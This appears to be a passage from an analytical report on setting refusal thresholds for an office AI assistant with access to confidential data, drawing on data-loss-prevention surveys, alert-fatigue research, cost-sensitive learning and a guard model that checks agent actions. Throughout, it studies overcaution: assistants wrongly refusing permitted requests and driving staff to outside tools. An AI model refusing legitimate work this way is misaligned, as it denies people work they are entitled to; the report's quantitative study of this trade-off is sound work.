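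The surveys are good evidence that false alarms are a common burden. The telecommunications company's reviewed alerts are better evidence of precision, though they come from one firm.

In the 2026 survey, only 16% of respondents whose organisations had lost data reported that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. This figure may understate the share of leaks that DLP stops, because a blocked email does little damage and people are less likely to remember it as their most significant incident.

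### How firms tune rules, and why they loosen them

Cyberhaven's guide recommends listing authorised data flows before writing any rules. An exception for the payroll processor, for example, would prevent a false alarm every month. The guide also recommends using analysts' dismissals to improve the rules, since many older tools keep raising alerts that analysts have already dismissed.

Cyberhaven acknowledges that narrower rules usually miss more real violations. For example, an exclusion for zip codes could let through a Social Security number typed in the same format. The company claims that its product avoids this trade-off by tracking where data came from, and that it produces 90% fewer false positives. But the company gives no matching figure for missed leaks, so the product may simply raise fewer alerts overall.

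Before introducing a rule, a firm can test it on past incidents. This shows how many old false alarms a narrower rule would remove and how many known losses it would miss. It can't show which extra messages a broader rule would flag, because the old rules never flagged them. To find those, the firm can run the new rule in observation mode, which records matches in live traffic without warning or blocking anyone. Faiz and colleagues describe DLP as an auditing system by default, so observation is a natural starting point.

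Organisations often soften DLP enforcement after complaints from the business. In the 2026 survey, 71% of respondents said their security teams had met resistance to enforcement during the previous two years. *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, of those organisations, 66% reduced enforcement for particular teams or uses, 8% reduced it everywhere, and 3% cut back or paused the whole programme. In all, 54% of survey respondents had softened enforcement.

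Exempting particular teams can be sensible, because false alarms disrupt some teams much more than others, but it can also remove protection where a firm needs it most. In Cyberhaven's survey, 34% of respondents had disabled DLP for human resources and 32% for finance. These departments handle much of a firm's confidential data and have many legitimate reasons to send it. A narrow exception for the payroll processor would have been much safer than turning the tool off.

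Firms also don't always block the channels they fear most. In the 2026 survey, 48% of respondents called generative AI a top risk and 10% said the same of removable media, but only 22% strictly blocked generative AI, while 31% strictly blocked removable media. Mitchell doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps most employees can work without memory sticks, so wrongly blocking one does little harm.

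### From alerts to refusals

A DLP alert usually goes to an analyst, and the sender may never know about it, so a false alert mainly wastes the security team's time. A wrong refusal from an assistant holds up the user immediately. Blocking an email is closer to a refusal, but at the IRS a person reviews the block afterwards.

That review also gives a firm a record of which alerts were real, which it needs for tuning. Faiz and colleagues could calculate precision only because reviewers had made those decisions. A firm whose assistant refuses requests without any follow-up will have no such record. At the middle setting, the assistant refuses about 209 requests a day. Checking them all would take one reviewer more than 17 hours at 12 an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed for security alerts, so most firms would have to review a sample.

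Warnings are harder to adapt for an assistant. A DLP tool can warn an employee who is about to send a file and then let the employee go ahead. The employee already has the file, so the warning reveals nothing, and it may catch an honest mistake. But a person who asks an assistant for a salary doesn't have it yet, so letting a curious teammate dismiss the warning and see the number would itself cause a leak. Asking for a reason and then answering makes more sense for a payroll officer, whose role already permits access to salaries.

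When only part of a message is confidential, an assistant can withhold less than a DLP tool does. A DLP tool that finds one salary in a ten-page report will often block the whole email. An assistant writing the same report can leave out the salary and deliver the rest. If a firm designed its assistant to refuse the whole request instead, it would cause over-refusals that it could easily avoid.

Observation mode only partly suits assistants. When a firm runs a new DLP rule without enforcing it, employees can send only what they could already send. But when it gives a new assistant access to personnel files and only records which answers the assistant should have refused, it creates leaks that were not possible before. The firm should therefore start with users who may already see the material, or with an assistant that can retrieve only what each user can already open.

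Once the assistant is in use, the firm can log every request, including those the assistant answered. It can test a stricter threshold on a past day's requests without affecting anyone. In the running example, moving from the lenient setting to the middle one would add about 180 refusals a day. A reviewer who read them all would find only one or two correct.

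## How do people respond to false alarms and wrong refusals?

Reviewers who have seen many false or unimportant alerts tend to pay less attention to the next one, which researchers call alert fatigue. Users can't ignore a refusal the way reviewers can ignore an alert, but a user who is wrongly refused may take the work to another, less secure tool. A stricter threshold can therefore cause some leaks as well as prevent others.

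### What security analysts count as false

Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to check alarms about possible attacks. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them British. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

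Most of the alarms in the 99% were what one analyst called "benign triggers". The tool had correctly detected something, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation knew about it and had a business reason to leave it alone. Other alarms were mistakes. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data.

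An assistant might raise a false alarm by refusing to quote a pay range from a public job advert because the text looks like salary data, or it might wrongly refuse to give the payroll officer a real salary. A reviewer should record which mistake occurred, because a better salary detector would help only with the job advert.

Several analysts also distrusted alarms that came without an explanation, since they had to work out the cause themselves. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which a new tool detected the attackers' software but the security team in Minneapolis took no action. The team had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Switching off such features is common because most security teams don't trust their tools enough to let them disrupt the business. A firm whose assistant refuses requests without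 human review has accepted the kind of automatic blocking those teams avoid.

Interviews can't show how often analysts miss real attacks because of false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem.

### Doctors who override drug alerts

Hospitals have better data on how people respond to warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about the dose, an allergy or another medicine, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data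 Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that someone may override an alert because it is a duplicate or the patient is a known exception.

Someone has to read the patients' records to tell good overrides from bad ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this for 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert | Unclear |
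|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alerts (28)** | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alerts (354)** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant, which is not far from the 4.5% precision of refusals at the middle setting. The doctors distinguished between relevant and irrelevant alerts to some extent, but they still overrode 54% of the relevant ones, compared with 96% of the irrelevant ones. The sample covered 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the results may be worse than for alerts in general. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant.

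Removing unimportant alerts seems to make clinicians accept more of those that remain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care practices that had screened their drug-interaction alerts to cut down on unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 remaining alerts, a higher rate than in most override studies, but the study had no comparison group with unscreened alerts.

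A few rules may cause a large share of false alarms and wrong refusals. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that, at one institution in the first half of 2023, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. A firm could check for the same pattern by sorting wrong refusals by topic. If a few topics account for most of them, fixing the refusals on those topics would harm confidentiality less than loosening the threshold for every request.

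### Is it the repetition or the falsity?

If reviewers lose interest because most alerts are false, the firm needs a more accurate system. If they lose interest because they keep seeing the same message, the firm could instead remove duplicates or change how the alerts look. Most field studies can't separate the two causes because irrelevant alerts also tend to repeat.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care between January 2010 and June 2013. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that the same clinician had already seen for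 the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference to acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand. Their 10% figure therefore mixes the effect of repetition with that of irrelevance. Part of it may also come from dismissals causing repeats, since a dismissed reminder is likely to reappear at a later visit. The same problem affects *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where prescribers with more than 20 kidney-related alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for other prescribers. A doctor who ignores such alerts and keeps prescribing the same drugs will receive more of them.

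Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians grew tired of new reminders over time. Of six reminders, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak in responses followed by a fall. Patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as participants saw the warnings repeatedly, and recovered only partly overnight. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance changed, for example when they turned red or jiggled. In a three-week field experiment, phone users became less likely to heed warnings about app permissions, but the decline was again smaller when the warnings' appearance changed. Since only the appearance changed, repetition must reduce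 attention even when the warnings are no less accurate.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had faulty ones. Over 80 trials, half of which contained a real failure, one faulty alarm caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which error to expect.

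Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid. They also followed the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent, probably because they were checking the gauge anyway. Their ability to detect failures (d′) was 2.0, worse than the 2.6 with the miss-prone aid and the 3.0 with no alarm at all.

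Each group had only about eight students. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 in the perfect-alarm group, so some of the harm may have come from the extra interruptions. Still, 56% of the false-alarm group's alarms were correct, a much higher share than a reviewer would see at most of the assistant's settings.

### When false alarms do little harm

Some studies find that people don't respond less to alarms when more of them are false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that controllers received at work about aircraft that might come too close to each other, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert, so they were evidently watching the traffic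 themselves. Results from driving experiments are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings that included false alarms whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

The air-traffic result suggests giving reviewers enough information to judge a refusal for themselves. If a reviewer sees the request, the asker's role and the relevant access rule, the assistant's poor record matters less. A reviewer who sees only "possible disclosure of pay data" can judge the refusal by little except the fact that most earlier ones were wrong.

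### The compliance budget

Users experience wrong refusals as delays to their own work. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the burden of complying and the benefit to the employee. The "budget" is the amount of inconvenience people will accept from security demands before they start to comply less.

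Suppose the firm in the running example has 2,000 employees who use the assistant equally. Each would get a wrong refusal about once every 100 working days at the lenient setting, every 10 at the middle setting and every two at the strict setting. An employee might forgive one wrong refusal in 100 days but look for alternatives after one every other day. If so, a larger share of refused users would go elsewhere at stricter settings, and the firm couldn't safely predict that share from experience at the middle setting.

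Passwords, training courses and every other security measure draw on the same compliance budget. Beautement and colleagues recommend using it where compliance matters most. For an assistant, that would mean reserving strict settings for material such as the planned merger.

Seventeen interviews can explain why people break rules but can't establish how often they do. A larger interview study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying with security policies and found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Neither study involved AI assistants.

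Workarounds can also look like compliance. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors appeared from the software's log to have followed 182 of the 382 alerts. But Park and colleagues read the records and found that in at least 155 of those 182 cases, the doctors had withdrawn the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. A firm that logs only its assistant's refusals may also mistake workarounds for compliance, because a user who drops a request may have found the answer another way.

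Hospital alerts can also cause harm when users have no easy workaround. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. In one study, however, an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin was nearly impossible to override, and it delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Of the hospital examples, this alert is the most similar to an assistant's refusal because it stopped users instead of just warning them.

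### Do refusals send people to other tools?

Staff send a lot of company data to outside AI tools. Zscaler, which sells security software, analysed its customers' traffic during 2025 and found that employees transferred 93% more data to AI tools than in the previous year (Palmer, 2026, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*). The 93% appears to cover company data in general, not just the sensitive data mentioned in the headline. Zscaler also counted more than 410 million violations of data-loss-prevention rules involving ChatGPT, up 99%.

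The violations grew about as fast as the total amount of data, so the increase may reflect more use of AI rather than more carelessness. The violations are also counts of software alerts, many of which could be false. Grammarly received the most data, with 38% of the total. People mostly use it to improve text they already have, so a refusal from an office assistant is an unlikely reason for those transfers.

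Fear of leaks has kept some firms from introducing an approved assistant at all, which leaves employees without its help even for harmless requests. In a survey by CoreView, which sells management and security tools for Microsoft 365, two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Microsoft Copilot over concerns that it could expose confidential data. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents in those organisations feared that people could use the AI to find the organisation's confidential information.

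Neither company's figures show what employees did after a refusal or a cancelled rollout. Staff may prefer outside tools because those tools are familiar, work better or are already open in another window. Refusals plausibly push some people towards unapproved tools, but these figures are not direct evidence of that.

### How little diversion it takes

A firm can still calculate how much diversion would matter. In the running example, moving from the middle to the strict setting prevents 0.4 leaks a day and adds about 799 wrong refusals. If a share *q* of the extra refusals leads to a leak somewhere else, the net number of leaks prevented is

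0.4 − 799 × *q*.

This reaches zero when *q* is 0.4 / 799, or about 1 in 2,000. Above that, the strict setting causes more leaks than it prevents.

| Change of setting | Leaks prevented a day | Extra wrong refusals a day | Diversion that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to middle | 1.5 | 180 | 1 in 120 |
| Middle to strict | 0.4 | 799 | 1 in 2,000 |

If 1 in 500 extra refusals led to a leak elsewhere, moving from the lenient to the middle threshold would still prevent a net 1.1 leaks a day, but moving from the middle to the strict threshold would add a net 1.2.

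Users who are refused can still leak material they already have. A payroll officer who asks for a single salary and gets no answer has nothing to leak, but one who asks the assistant to check a spreadsheet of forty salaries already has the file and can upload it to a public chatbot. If only a tenth of the extra refusals involve material the user already has, the gain from refusing more often disappears when 1 in 200 of those cases leads to a leak.

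The calculation also treats every leak as equally harmful. If a diverted leak did a tenth as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even point would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. That could be right if the outside provider keeps the upload private and deletes it soon afterwards. But the spreadsheet exposes forty people's salaries, whereas the curious teammate learns one. If each exposed salary counts separately, the gain vanishes when 1 in 80,000 extra refusals leads to such an upload.

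The argument against strict settings is strongest where forbidden requests are rare. If 1 request in 100 were forbidden instead of 1 in 1,000, the strict setting would prevent 4 more leaks a day than the middle one, and the break-even point would be about 1 in 200.

Measuring *q* would be hard because some employees upload files to outside tools anyway, and only the additional uploads count. A firm could give randomly chosen teams the strict setting and the rest the middle one, then compare their uploads. Even with the whole firm on the strict setting, 20 working days would produce about 16,000 extra refusals but, at the break-even rate, only eight extra leaks. Uploads of any company file would be easier to detect, though not all of them would be leaks.

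### Can explanations and appeals reduce the harm?

A defender of the strict setting can reply that users leave because refusals are unexplained and final, so the firm should fix those problems instead of loosening the threshold. Clear reasons might help a user rephrase a request, and an override or a quick appeal would give the payroll officer a faster way to get help than an outside chatbot.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with the help of an imperfect detector. The detector was equally accurate in two conditions, but it raised false alarms on 12% of mine-free images in one and 24% in the other. The researchers told half the participants the false-alarm rate beforehand. These participants trusted the detector more and were about equally inclined to report a mine in both conditions.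 Uninformed participants became more inclined to report mines when the detector raised more false alarms. Knowing the rate didn't make participants better at finding mines.

Doubling the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in Knocton and colleagues' experiment. This is less surprising than it sounds, because half of the images contained a mine, so the share of correct alarms fell only from 87% to 79%. At the middle setting, more than 95% of refusals are wrong, and telling staff this probably wouldn't increase their trust. Knocton and colleagues also told people the detector's overall error rate, not the reason for a particular alarm, and nobody was blocked from doing anything. Their experiment modestly supports openness, but it doesn't test whether explaining a refusal keeps users from going elsewhere.

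Overrides and warnings that users can dismiss suit only people whose role already permits access. Anyone could appeal to a human reviewer, but reviewing appeals takes staff time. At the strict setting, the assistant refuses about 1,009 requests a day. If users appealed every refusal and a reviewer could handle 12 appeals an hour, the firm would need more than ten full-time reviewers.

Those reviewers would also be prone to alert fatigue, because only about 1 in 100 appeals would come from someone the assistant had correctly refused. If they wrongly approved just 4% of the 9.9 forbidden requests a day, that would add 0.4 leaks a day and cancel the advantage over a middle setting without appeals. The doctors in Seoul overrode 54% of relevant alerts. Reviewers should do much better than that because they don't have patients waiting, but a firm should check by adding some known forbidden requests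 to the queue and counting how many they approve.

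## How do costs turn into a threshold?

A firm that knows its assistant's error rates still has to decide how many over-refusals do as much harm as one leak. If it thinks disclosing a salary is as harmful as 500 wrong refusals, its cost ratio is 500. A short calculation then gives the best threshold. Settling on the ratio is much harder than the calculation, but a rough range is often enough.

### The rule for one request

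Suppose a request has probability *p* of being forbidden. Let L be the cost of a leak and R the cost of an over-refusal. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × L, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × R. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

*p* > R / (R + L).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule for classifiers whose two errors have different costs. If a leak costs 500 times as much as an over-refusal, the assistant should refuse when the probability that a request is not permitted exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. It should therefore refuse even a request that is 99% likely to be permitted. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where declining a large card payment can be rational even if the payment is probably legitimate.

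The rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that, for example, 90% of the requests that score 0.9 are forbidden. A model's raw score may not be calibrated. Requests for which the model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.1 might almost never be forbidden, or they might usually be forbidden.

Scores will also be too high if the classifier learned from data in which forbidden requests were much more common than they are in the office. Elkan gives a correction for this, which assumes that only the mix of requests has changed. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted requests, a score of 0.9 means the odds that the request is forbidden are 9 to 1. If only 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden in practice, the correction divides those odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. That is high enough to refuse at a cost ratio of 500, but not at 50, where the threshold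 is about 2%.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

Few firms could check whether a probability as low as 0.2% is accurate. Elkan notes that some classifiers give badly exaggerated probabilities but still rank cases well, and recommends finding the threshold for those by experiment. A firm can do this with its measured error rates. As before, let b be the base rate, c the correct-refusal rate and o the over-refusal rate. The expected cost per request is

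b × (1 − c) × L + (1 − b) × o × R.

On a ROC plot, all the points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with a slope of

(1 − b) / b × R / L.

The firm can find the lowest-cost setting on a plot of correct refusals against over-refusals by sliding a line of fixed slope down from the top left corner until it touches a setting. The slope is the number of percentage points of correct refusals that the firm must gain to offset each extra point of over-refusals. If 1 in 1,000 requests should be refused and a leak costs 500 times as much as an over-refusal, the slope is about 2.

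In the running example, going from the lenient to the middle setting gains 8.3 points of correct refusals for each additional point of over-refusals, which is well worth it. Going from the middle to the strict setting gains only 0.5 points, which is not worth it. The best setting changes at cost ratios of 999 / 8.3, or about 120, and 999 / 0.5, or about 2,000.

The table shows the daily cost of each setting, measured in over-refusals.

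| One leak is worth | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 over-refusals | **120** | 225 | 1,004 |
| 500 over-refusals | 1,020 | **450** | 1,049 |
| 5,000 over-refusals | 10,020 | 2,700 | **1,499** |

Never refusing is best when a leak is less than 2.5 times as bad as an over-refusal. The lenient setting is best from there to about 120 times, the middle one from about 120 to about 2,000, and the strict one from about 2,000 to about 90,000. Above that, refusing everything is best, so a firm with a ratio that high shouldn't connect the assistant to the material.

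A firm with a cost ratio of 50 does better with the lenient setting than with the middle one. The lenient setting already makes most of the middle setting's correct refusals, and moving to the middle setting adds 120 over-refusals for each further leak prevented. On average, the middle setting makes about 21 wrong refusals for each correct one. Because that average is below 50, the middle setting is better than never refusing, but the average doesn't show whether it is better than the lenient setting.

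Gaffney and Ulvila applied expected cost to intrusion detectors in 2001 and extended the method to pairs of detectors in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003). They used figures from a 1998 test that simulated the network of an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions in a day. They compared one detector's five settings, assuming that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The best setting caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 15 in every 100,000 harmless sessions, missing about 12 intrusions and raising about 99 false alarms a day. If fewer than about 1 session in 15 million were an intrusion, ignoring every alarm would have the lowest expected cost. If more than 0.7% were intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion would have the lowest expected cost.

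### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a wrong refusal wastes six minutes of an employee's time, and an hour of that time costs the firm $50. An over-refusal then costs $5, and the boundaries of 120 and 2,000 become $600 and $10,000. The firm only has to decide whether the average leak costs less than $600, more than $10,000 or something in between, so it doesn't need an exact figure.

R is the difference in cost between refusing a permitted request and answering it, so the firm must count it only once. If the firm records $5 as the cost of a refusal and another $5 as the benefit of an answer, it doubles R and halves the cost ratio. Elkan warns that people easily make such mistakes when they measure costs from different starting points, and recommends measuring every outcome against the situation before the decision.

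Costs can also differ between requests. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. An assistant can likewise use a lower threshold for refusing requests about a planned merger than for refusing requests about a salary.

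Ulvila and Gaffney recommend that organisations estimate costs from their own experience, because industry surveys can suggest only a rough range. They count both the responder's time and the disruption to users as costs of a false alarm.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they hand over documents in a lawsuit. They may withhold privileged documents, such as a client's correspondence with its lawyers, but must produce the other relevant ones. In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani show how to price both disclosing a privileged document and withholding one that should be produced. If disclosing one privileged document has a 2% chance of leading to a $100,000 settlement, the expected cost is $2,000.

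Wrongly withholding a document might cost nothing until the lawyers have withheld 4% too many. Then the other side might challenge the whole review, and the client might settle for the same $100,000. If there are 500 privileged documents, that takes 20 mistakes, which average $5,000 each. In this example a leak costs less than half as much as wrongly withholding a document, so leaks are not always the costlier error.

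The cost of an assistant's over-refusals may rise in a similar way, because frequent refusals can drive staff to other tools. If so, each over-refusal costs more at the strict setting than at the lenient one, and the strict setting is worthwhile only at a ratio well above 2,000.

### Limiting one error instead

A firm that doesn't want to assign a cost to leaks can set a limit on one error rate and then minimise the other. For example, it might cap the leak rate at 2%, or the over-refusal rate at 1%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach for statistical tests in the 1930s.

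| Rule | Setting chosen | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Least expected cost, with a leak worth 500 over-refusals | Middle | 120 to 2,000 |
| Leak rate of at most 2% | Strict | Above 2,000 |
| Over-refusal rate of at most 1% | Lenient | Below 120 |

A limit on leaks suits a firm that has promised a client or regulator a certain level of protection. It is simple to state, and the firm can test it without knowing the base rate. However, it doesn't cap over-refusals. If only 1 request in 10,000 were forbidden, the limit would still require the strict setting, even though moving up from the middle setting would then add about 20,000 over-refusals for each leak prevented.

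A limit on over-refusals makes sense when staff will abandon the assistant beyond a certain point, or when people with limited time must review every refusal. But the limit can become dangerous if forbidden requests grow more common. At a base rate of 1 in 100, it would still rule out the middle setting, even though that setting would prevent 15 more leaks a day than the lenient one, with only about 12 more over-refusals for each leak prevented.

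Ulvila and Gaffney reject fixed limits and targets as measures of a detector because none takes account of the costs, the base rate and the whole ROC curve together. They are right about comparing detectors, but a limit can still help a firm choose a setting if the firm works out the cost ratio the limit implies and checks that it can defend that ratio. For example, a manager who wouldn't accept delaying 2,000 colleagues to protect one salary shouldn't approve the 2% limit on leaks.

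### When the costs are only roughly known

Decision-curve analysis compares settings across a range of cost ratios. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 to judge whether medical prediction models would improve decisions about treatment. For an assistant, the calculation is

net benefit = leaks prevented − (wrong refusals / cost ratio).

Net benefit is measured in leaks, so a net benefit of 8 a day is as good as preventing eight leaks a day without wrongly refusing anyone. An assistant that never refuses has a net benefit of zero.

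| Cost ratio | Lenient | Middle | Strict | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **7.6** | 5.5 | −10.1 | −190 |
| 200 | 7.9 | **8.5** | 4.9 | −40 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | **9.3** | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 5,000 | 8.0 | 9.5 | **9.7** | 8.0 |

Managers who disagree about whether a leak is as bad as 200 or 1,000 over-refusals don't need to settle the question, because the middle setting is best throughout that range. If a leak is only as bad as 50 over-refusals, the strict setting is worse than never refusing.

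If the firm's range is 50 to 1,000, the lenient setting is better below a ratio of 120 and the middle setting is better above it. The firm can then compare how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. Choosing the middle setting when the true ratio is 50 wastes the equivalent of about 105 over-refusals a day, while choosing the lenient setting when the true ratio is 1,000 wastes about 1,320. The firm should therefore choose the middle setting unless it is fairly sure that the low figure is right.

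### Rare, very large losses

Expected harm depends on the average harm per leak, and a few disasters can dominate that average. Suppose that 999 leaks in 1,000 each do as much harm as 100 over-refusals, and the remaining one does as much as a million. The average leak then does as much harm as about 1,100 over-refusals, which justifies the middle setting, although the typical leak would justify only the lenient one. If the worst leak were ten times as bad, the average would be about 10,100, and the strict setting would do the least expected harm.

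A firm can't reliably learn this average from its own records. At the lenient setting, the assistant leaks twice a day, or 500 times in a year of 250 working days. There is a 61% chance that none of those leaks is a disaster. If none is, the firm would conclude that a leak is as bad as 100 over-refusals and see no reason to change the setting.

The expected cost also doesn't reflect whether the firm would survive a disastrous leak. With these figures, one would happen about once every two years at the lenient setting, every eight years at the middle setting and every 40 years at the strict one. A firm that could go bankrupt after one disastrous leak should consider those intervals as well as the expected cost.

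Oard and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for figures known to be uncertain, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions. They suggest adding a margin for surprises that nobody has thought of. Their example is James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that the Apollo programme would cost $20 billion after his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. The size of such a margin is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that surprises will add nothing to the total.

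If all the million-scale leaks concern the merger, using a stricter setting for that topic alone is better than adding a margin everywhere.

### Asking, or passing the request to a person

An assistant doesn't have to choose between answering and refusing. In work on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow showed when a machine should decline to decide and leave a case for someone else. Let H be the cost of having a person review a request, and assume for now that the person always decides correctly. Review is cheapest when H is less than both *p* × L and (1 − *p*) × R, so *p* must lie between

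H / L and 1 − H / R.

Suppose a leak costs $2,500, an over-refusal costs $5, and a review costs $7 in staff time and waiting. Review is never worth it, because refusing costs at most $5. Now suppose an over-refusal costs $50, because it delays a colleague's pay. The assistant should answer when the probability that answering would cause a leak is below about 0.3%, refuse when it is above 86%, and pass everything in between to a person. Human review is therefore worth its cost only when leaks and over-refusals are both expensive.

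Oard and colleagues add the cost of reviewers' mistakes to the cost of review. If a reviewer wrongly approves 4% of forbidden requests, a review costs an extra *p* × 0.04 × L.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, July 2026) presents a small guard model that checks each action an AI agent proposes. The guard allows the action, asks the user to confirm it or refuses it. It covers office actions in general, such as sharing files and closing support tickets. It should ask if, for example, a payment has no amount or someone has passed on an approval second-hand. It should refuse if the agent is about to send internal data to an unauthorised recipient.

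The guard assigns a probability to each of the three decisions and refuses if refusal is the most probable. Otherwise it calculates

P(carry out) / [P(carry out) + P(ask)]

and lets the action go ahead only if the result is at least τ. Raising τ leads to more questions without any retraining.

Chen and colleagues describe three operating points. The first limits needless questions to 5% of the actions that should go ahead, the second limits missed questions to 5% of the actions that need one, and the third minimises the sum of the two rates. On their main test, the sum was lowest at τ = 0.68, with 5.05% needless and 4.96% missed questions. That threshold meets the second limit and barely exceeds the first, so the choice of rule hardly matters with a guard this accurate.

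Minimising the sum of the two error rates implicitly sets a cost ratio. For an assistant with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives one leak the same weight as 999 over-refusals. In the running example, it would select the middle setting however serious the firm considers leaks.

The best τ by this measure was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These differences must come from how well the guard's scores separate the cases on each service, because the sum of the two rates doesn't include how much damage an error does. Chen and colleagues instead present them as riskier services needing more caution. A firm that worries more about passwords would have to raise τ further.

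The threshold also didn't carry over well to a new service. On an email system that wasn't in the guard's training data, needless questions rose to 16.5% and missed questions to 7.7%. The guard was still more accurate overall than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though it had the advantage of training on the same labelling rules.

Moving τ never changes which actions the guard refuses, so an operator can't use it to weaken refusals by accident or to make them stricter. The guard refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused, and it has to catch the rest by asking questions. It refuses only when refusal is the most probable of three decisions, which requires a probability of at least a third, far above the 0.2% threshold for a cost ratio of 500.

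Those questions go to the user, who can sensibly confirm an action by their own agent. Like warnings that users can dismiss, asking the user doesn't work when the user may not be entitled to the answer. An office assistant should instead ask for something it can check, such as the number of an open payroll case, or ask someone in human resources.

### Giving part of the answer

When an assistant can leave out one detail and answer the rest, R is the value of that detail to the user. If the detail adds nothing, R and the threshold are both zero. The assistant should then leave the detail out, however unlikely it is to be forbidden.

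Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, found that some details add nothing. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time and had a reward model score the answers. In requests to carry out a task, removing health details slightly raised the score, by 0.19 points on average, while removing details about social relationships lowered it by 14.25. These were users' prompts to an outside model, not company records, but they show how much R can vary between details in the same kind of task.

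Liu and colleagues also compared removing a detail with replacing it with an invented one. For health details in task requests, removal scored 14 points better because the model based its answer on the invented condition. Replacement did slightly better in personal conversations, where an invented condition still let the model respond with sympathy. An office assistant mostly handles task requests, so it should normally remove the detail. Readers can still sometimes infer what was removed from a detail left in, such as a job title.

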